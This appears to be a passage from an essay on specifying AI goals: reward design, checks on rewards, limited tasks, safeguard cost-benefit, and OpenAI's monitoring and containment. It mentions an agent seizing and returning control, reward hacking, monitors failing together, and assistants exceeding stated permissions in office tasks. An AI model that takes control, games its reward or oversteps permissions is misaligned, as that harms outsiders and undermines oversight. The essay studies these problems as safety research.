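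Byrnes calls rewards of this kind non-behaviourist, because they depend on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does. Besides sympathy, he discusses a reward for imagining other people's approval, which he thinks explains pride and much of people's respect for norms. He is also interested in agents that care about how they reach a result, such as an agent that wants people to stay in control throughout. An agent that only wanted people in control at the end could take over and hand power back later. Another idea is to stop adjusting an agent's motives before they fit the reward too closely.

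A common objection to any such programme is that no single number stays safe once an agent optimises it hard enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results support this for rewards that leave something out. Byrnes partly agrees, saying that an agent whose motives fit its reward too well will exploit the reward's errors. But he argues, much as Turner does, that an agent doesn't have to pursue its reward. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they foresee that it would change what they want, even though taking it would be highly rewarding. If an agent's concern for others can resist later rewards in the same way, the reward doesn't have to be flawless. However, the designer must then predict which motives will form, and Byrnes says that nobody, himself included, has a workable plan for this.

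A reward for sympathetic thoughts also needs something that reads the agent's thoughts, so it has the same weakness as a penalty based on a classifier. Human sympathy is good evidence that a reward can cover people who give no feedback, but people don't reliably feel sympathy for distant strangers.

### Checking a reward before using it

A designer can also find out what a reward has left out before training anything on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of examples. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

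(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In their example, a reward gives a car 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A way of driving that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The three outcomes and this risky way of driving make six pairs. The person's ranking matches the reward's ranking on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The designer learns, without training a car, that the penalty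 for crashing is too small.

The researchers tested this on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. Each chose the better of two rewards for a simple game in which an agent looks for food and water. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking they had to match came from the game's own score, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people match a ranking they already have, but doesn't show whether that ranking is right.

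A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used rankings by a real person and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. With so few designers, these averages are very uncertain. The designers who saw it still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also turned the coefficient into a training target that software can optimise directly:

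average of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of two examples, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if she prefers the second, and α sets how sharply the target responds to differences between the totals. The function tanh keeps each term between −1 and 1, so a few badly mislabelled pairs can't dominate. As α grows without limit, the researchers prove, mistaken labels don't change the best reward, provided that the chance of a mistake is below one half for every pair. People who can't see a harm will get pairs involving it wrong nearly every time, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

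For externalities, the coefficient depends on which examples the designer includes. Suppose she compares 100 pairs, including 10 where the correct ranking depends on a loss to an outsider, and her reward gets only those 10 wrong. The coefficient is (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8, which looks respectable, but it is −1 on those 10 pairs alone. She could therefore calculate it separately for each affected group and have members of that group rank the examples. Muslimani and colleagues plan to study cases with several experts, though not this one. The contractor would still give no feedback on the assistant's real work, but a contractor could help rank the practice cases.

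### Protecting people who are never asked

Of these proposals, a limit that takes priority over the reward offers the most protection now to people who are never consulted, because it needs neither their feedback nor the user's sympathy. It suits harms that people already recognise well enough to write down, such as a cancelled booking or a message to a stranger. For other harms, assistance games with hidden facts look the most promising to try next, since developers could build them from existing language models and use the coefficient to check that the judge counts outsiders' losses. Byrnes's proposal could cover more harms, because an agent that minded harming people wouldn't need a list of them, but no one yet knows how to write the reward.

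## Whether better tools would make workarounds unnecessary

Until developers can write a reward that expresses goals like minimal externalities, they have to rely on workarounds, which are safeguards that limit the damage from a system whose goals nobody trusts. They can give an assistant access to one calendar instead of a whole server, make it wait for a person's approval, run it on an isolated machine, or have another program monitor its actions. These safeguards work from outside the system. If a calendar program blocks changes to other people's entries, those entries are safe whatever the assistant's goal is.

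### A goal that began as a fallback

The goal of minimal externalities was itself a fallback. The ambitious alternative is an AI that pursues everything people value. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He considers it far harder to train into a powerful system than a willingness to accept correction. Soares and others therefore want the first such systems to do something limited, with as few side effects as possible. The argument for limited tasks goes roughly like this:

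1. Once anybody can build a very powerful AI, others will soon be able to, and some of them will be careless.
2. The first developers will then have months or a few years, which is too little time to specify everything people value.
3. A limited task needs a much simpler goal, and a system that can do such tasks safely could help prevent a catastrophe.
4. People can then take their time over the larger goal.

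Supporters add that getting a goal 95% right is safer when the goal is narrow. If the task is to put a strawberry on a plate, the missing 5% might mean a broken plate. An AI that remakes the world according to human values could get most of them right and still do something terrible, such as keeping people alive forever in conditions nobody would want.

How safe "95% right" is depends on where the errors are. If the AI's estimate of every plan's value is within 5% of the truth, the plan it ranks highest is worth at least about 90% as much as the best one (0.95/1.05). But if it judges 95% of plans perfectly and greatly overrates the other 5%, it will almost certainly pick a bad plan after comparing just 100 random ones. A narrow task doesn't prevent this, as the example of Mickey's broom showed. The argument that 95% is good enough works only if the error isn't in the limit on side effects.

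Critics doubt that a limit on side effects is simpler to define than the larger goal of doing what a person wants. The larger goal might have a short mathematical definition, whereas "undesirable side effects" depends on a great many facts about what people mind. One reply is to restrict what the AI thinks about, for example to the contents of a small box in which it builds a machine. But the work could still affect the world outside the box, for instance by releasing a dangerous amount of heat. Supporters answer that the AI should also be only slightly more capable than people, and that its operators should put the box somewhere remote and watch for waste, which means that this version of the limited task depends on workarounds from the start.

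### The case for removing the safeguards

If designers could state the goal, check every result against it and train a system that kept to it everywhere, restrictions would prevent no harm but would still have drawbacks. Confirmation policies leave work undone when nobody is there to answer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Stricter security also delayed OpenAI's research.

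A safeguard is worth having if

p × c × H > k

where p is the chance that the system would do harm on a task, c is the share of harms that the safeguard stops, H is the size of the harm and k is the cost of the safeguard per task. Suppose approving a cancellation takes the manager one minute, a wrong cancellation costs other people four hours, and she catches three mistakes in four. Approval saves more time than it takes if the assistant makes this mistake more than once in 180 tasks. At a rate of 4%, close to the share of successful runs in the simulated office that broke a clearly stated limit, it saves about seven minutes per task. At one mistake in a thousand, it saves about eleven seconds and costs sixty.

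Better tools reduce p, so they should make some safeguards unnecessary. But several theoretical arguments suggest that p can't fall far enough, because no one can specify a goal completely.

### Contracts are incomplete too

One of these arguments comes from law and economics. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because nobody foresees every circumstance, drafting is expensive, or a court couldn't verify what happened. For example, an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday may not say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

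People can rely on incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that her contract doesn't mention. She expects that if she broke it, she would have to pay for it, lose future work or feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will also need norms from outside the reward. They want AI systems to predict whether a community would condemn an action in its context, and to count predicted condemnation against the action.

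This argument assumes that designers can't list every case. That limitation matters less for a modest goal, because "change nothing except this entry" covers changes that nobody foresaw. It matters more when interests conflict, because "minimise impact" doesn't distinguish between cases that may call for different actions. For example, the worker should perhaps break the vase if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, but perhaps not if those patients consider the vase sacred.

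The argument also relies on the assumption that a machine has no access to the norms a worker would consult. This assumption was more reasonable in 2018 than it is now, since language models can predict many of the objections people would raise. A system that reliably acted on those predictions would be an example of better specification, so this part of the argument doesn't support keeping workarounds.

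Some workarounds would still be necessary with better tools. A vase's owner can rely on a worker's good judgement, but can also go to court if the worker breaks it. Some cases are too unclear for anyone to predict, so somebody must have the authority to decide them. If a manager asks the assistant to cancel "the review" and there are two, only she knows which one she means. Her approval supplies information the assistant would need even if everyone trusted its goals.

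Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which suggests that improving only some of the tools could make matters worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. A developer who can measure an assistant's speed but not its effect on outsiders may likewise do better to reward speed only weakly. A more accurate measure of the task could increase externalities if it led the developer to reward the task more strongly.

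### Four worlds that nobody can rank

Even with unlimited time to write the goal, designers might find that their own principles conflict. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, bases this argument on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of the theorems he uses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four imaginary worlds:

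| World | Population | Comparison with the world above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 | – |
| B | The same people at 101, plus a huge crowd at 1 | At least as good: the original people gain, and the newcomers' lives are worth living |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 | At least as good: everyone is equal, and the huge crowd gains |
| D | As many people as in C, all at 3 | Better: everyone gains |

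It follows that D is better than A. But many people also believe that some small population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If A is such a small population, it is at least as good as D, which contradicts the claim that D is better. No function that gives each world a number can satisfy all four principles. Learning the function from people's choices doesn't help, since their choices reflect the same principles.

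Eckersley recommends objectives that leave some comparisons undecided, and he proves that at least two must be. If only the comparison between A and D is undecided, for example, the other three still imply that D is better. When an agent faces an undecided comparison, it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

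The contradiction depends on adding people, which cancelling a meeting doesn't do. If the population is fixed, a designer can rank outcomes by total welfare without this cycle. People may still object to the weights behind the ranking, but that doesn't make the goal impossible to state.

Eckersley anticipates the objection that present systems make only small changes, and answers that the same tensions already affect decisions in bureaucracies. His example is software that allocates doctors' time, and so trades off different patients' lifespans, quality of life and fertility. This is a good answer for hospitals but not for most office work. Even in a hospital, the theorem gives little reason to prefer human approval, because the person approving has the same conflicting principles. The theorem gives more reason to leave some questions open in the objective and to settle who may answer them.

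### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

A goal could also be consistent but take too long to communicate. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) examines how long people and capable AI systems would need to reach agreement. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives lower bounds on the communication required.

In this model, N agents, including both people and AIs, discuss M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same value for each objective. If ε is the largest difference they will tolerate, then in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

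M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

For a broad class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the bound also grows with D, the number of possible states. A calendar with 100 entries, each of which the assistant could keep or delete, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Agents that have limited computing power and learn by sampling may also need a huge number of samples to discover a rare but dangerous state. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

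That conclusion is too strong for modest goals. The proofs show only that some objectives and starting beliefs are this demanding. "Delete only the entry the user named" determines which deletions are allowed in all 10³⁰ states, and a program can apply it without sampling any of them. Missing some states when sampling also does harm only if the agent behaves badly in those states.

Externalities make the problem harder because they involve more people. Leaving out the factor for precision, the bound is 2 × 2² = 8 for a manager and an assistant who must agree on a task and one limit. Suppose we add 20 guests and replace the limit with a separate objective for each guest's losses. If all 22 agents must agree on all 21 objectives, the bound is 21 × 22², or about 10,000. If each guest only has to agree with the assistant about their own losses, and the manager with the assistant about the task,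 the bound is 21 × 2² = 84. So the result is a serious concern for attempts to capture everybody's values, but much less of one for a limit on the losses one assistant may cause each person.

Nayebi similarly recommends small sets of objectives and testing focused on the most dangerous situations. His own set has five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. An agent with these objectives would wait for human approval because deferring to people is part of its goal, so better specification would include this familiar workaround rather than replace it.

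### What OpenAI asks for

Developers have meanwhile had to decide how far to rely on their models' goals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access. It then improved the model's alignment, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

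After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that it was strengthening alignment, monitoring and containment together. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning organised around the same three measures, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Alignment training comes first, and includes cleaning up training tasks so that they don't reward cheating. Containment limits what the model can reach if alignment training fails, and monitoring is meant to detect harmful actions in time to stop them.

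The guidelines describe safety cases as "an aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI acknowledges that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

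By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also explained why OpenAI uses several safeguards at once: "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI depends more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment becomes more important as the model gets wider access, because a system that does useful work for people can't stay isolated from them.

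Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an assistant attempts something harmful in one task in 100, its permissions fail to block one attempt in ten, and a monitor misses one in five of those that get through. If these failures are independent, harm occurs in one task in 5,000. But suppose the harm is the contractor's wasted ticket. The assistant has no information about the ticket, the manager has permitted the cancellation, and the monitor detects nothing unusual. The extra layers then provide no protection because all the safeguards fail together.

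A monitor needs a good specification of harm as much as a reward does, so better tools for describing externalities would improve both. Workarounds are more useful against a system that attacks another company's servers, because a designer can block access to those servers without knowing who would be harmed or how much.

### Now, and with mature tools

Current systems need workarounds. Leading models still exceed clearly stated permissions in ordinary office tasks, and OpenAI itself says it can't yet rely on alignment. This conclusion doesn't depend on any of the impossibility arguments.

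Whether mature tools would make a safeguard unnecessary would depend on what it is for. Isolation and constant monitoring guard mainly against an agent with the wrong goal, so developers could relax them as that became less likely. They would still want backups and restricted permissions in case of software faults or stolen passwords. People would still have to answer questions that only they can answer. Courts and regulators would still have to protect outsiders from a manager who doesn't care about them.

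Developers would also need to know that the tools were mature. Even with Yudkowsky's textbook from the future, they would have to check that they had followed it correctly. If an assistant completes n representative tasks without a mistake, developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. In the calendar example, 540 clean tasks would show that the rate is below one in 180, so the manager could stop approving every cancellation. For an agent that could cause a disaster, the acceptable rate might be one in a million, which would take three million clean tasks to show. Those tasks would also have to include any situations where the agent might behave differently, and developers may not know what those are. To remove the restrictions safely, they would need other evidence, such as a proof about the system or a reliable way to inspect its goals.
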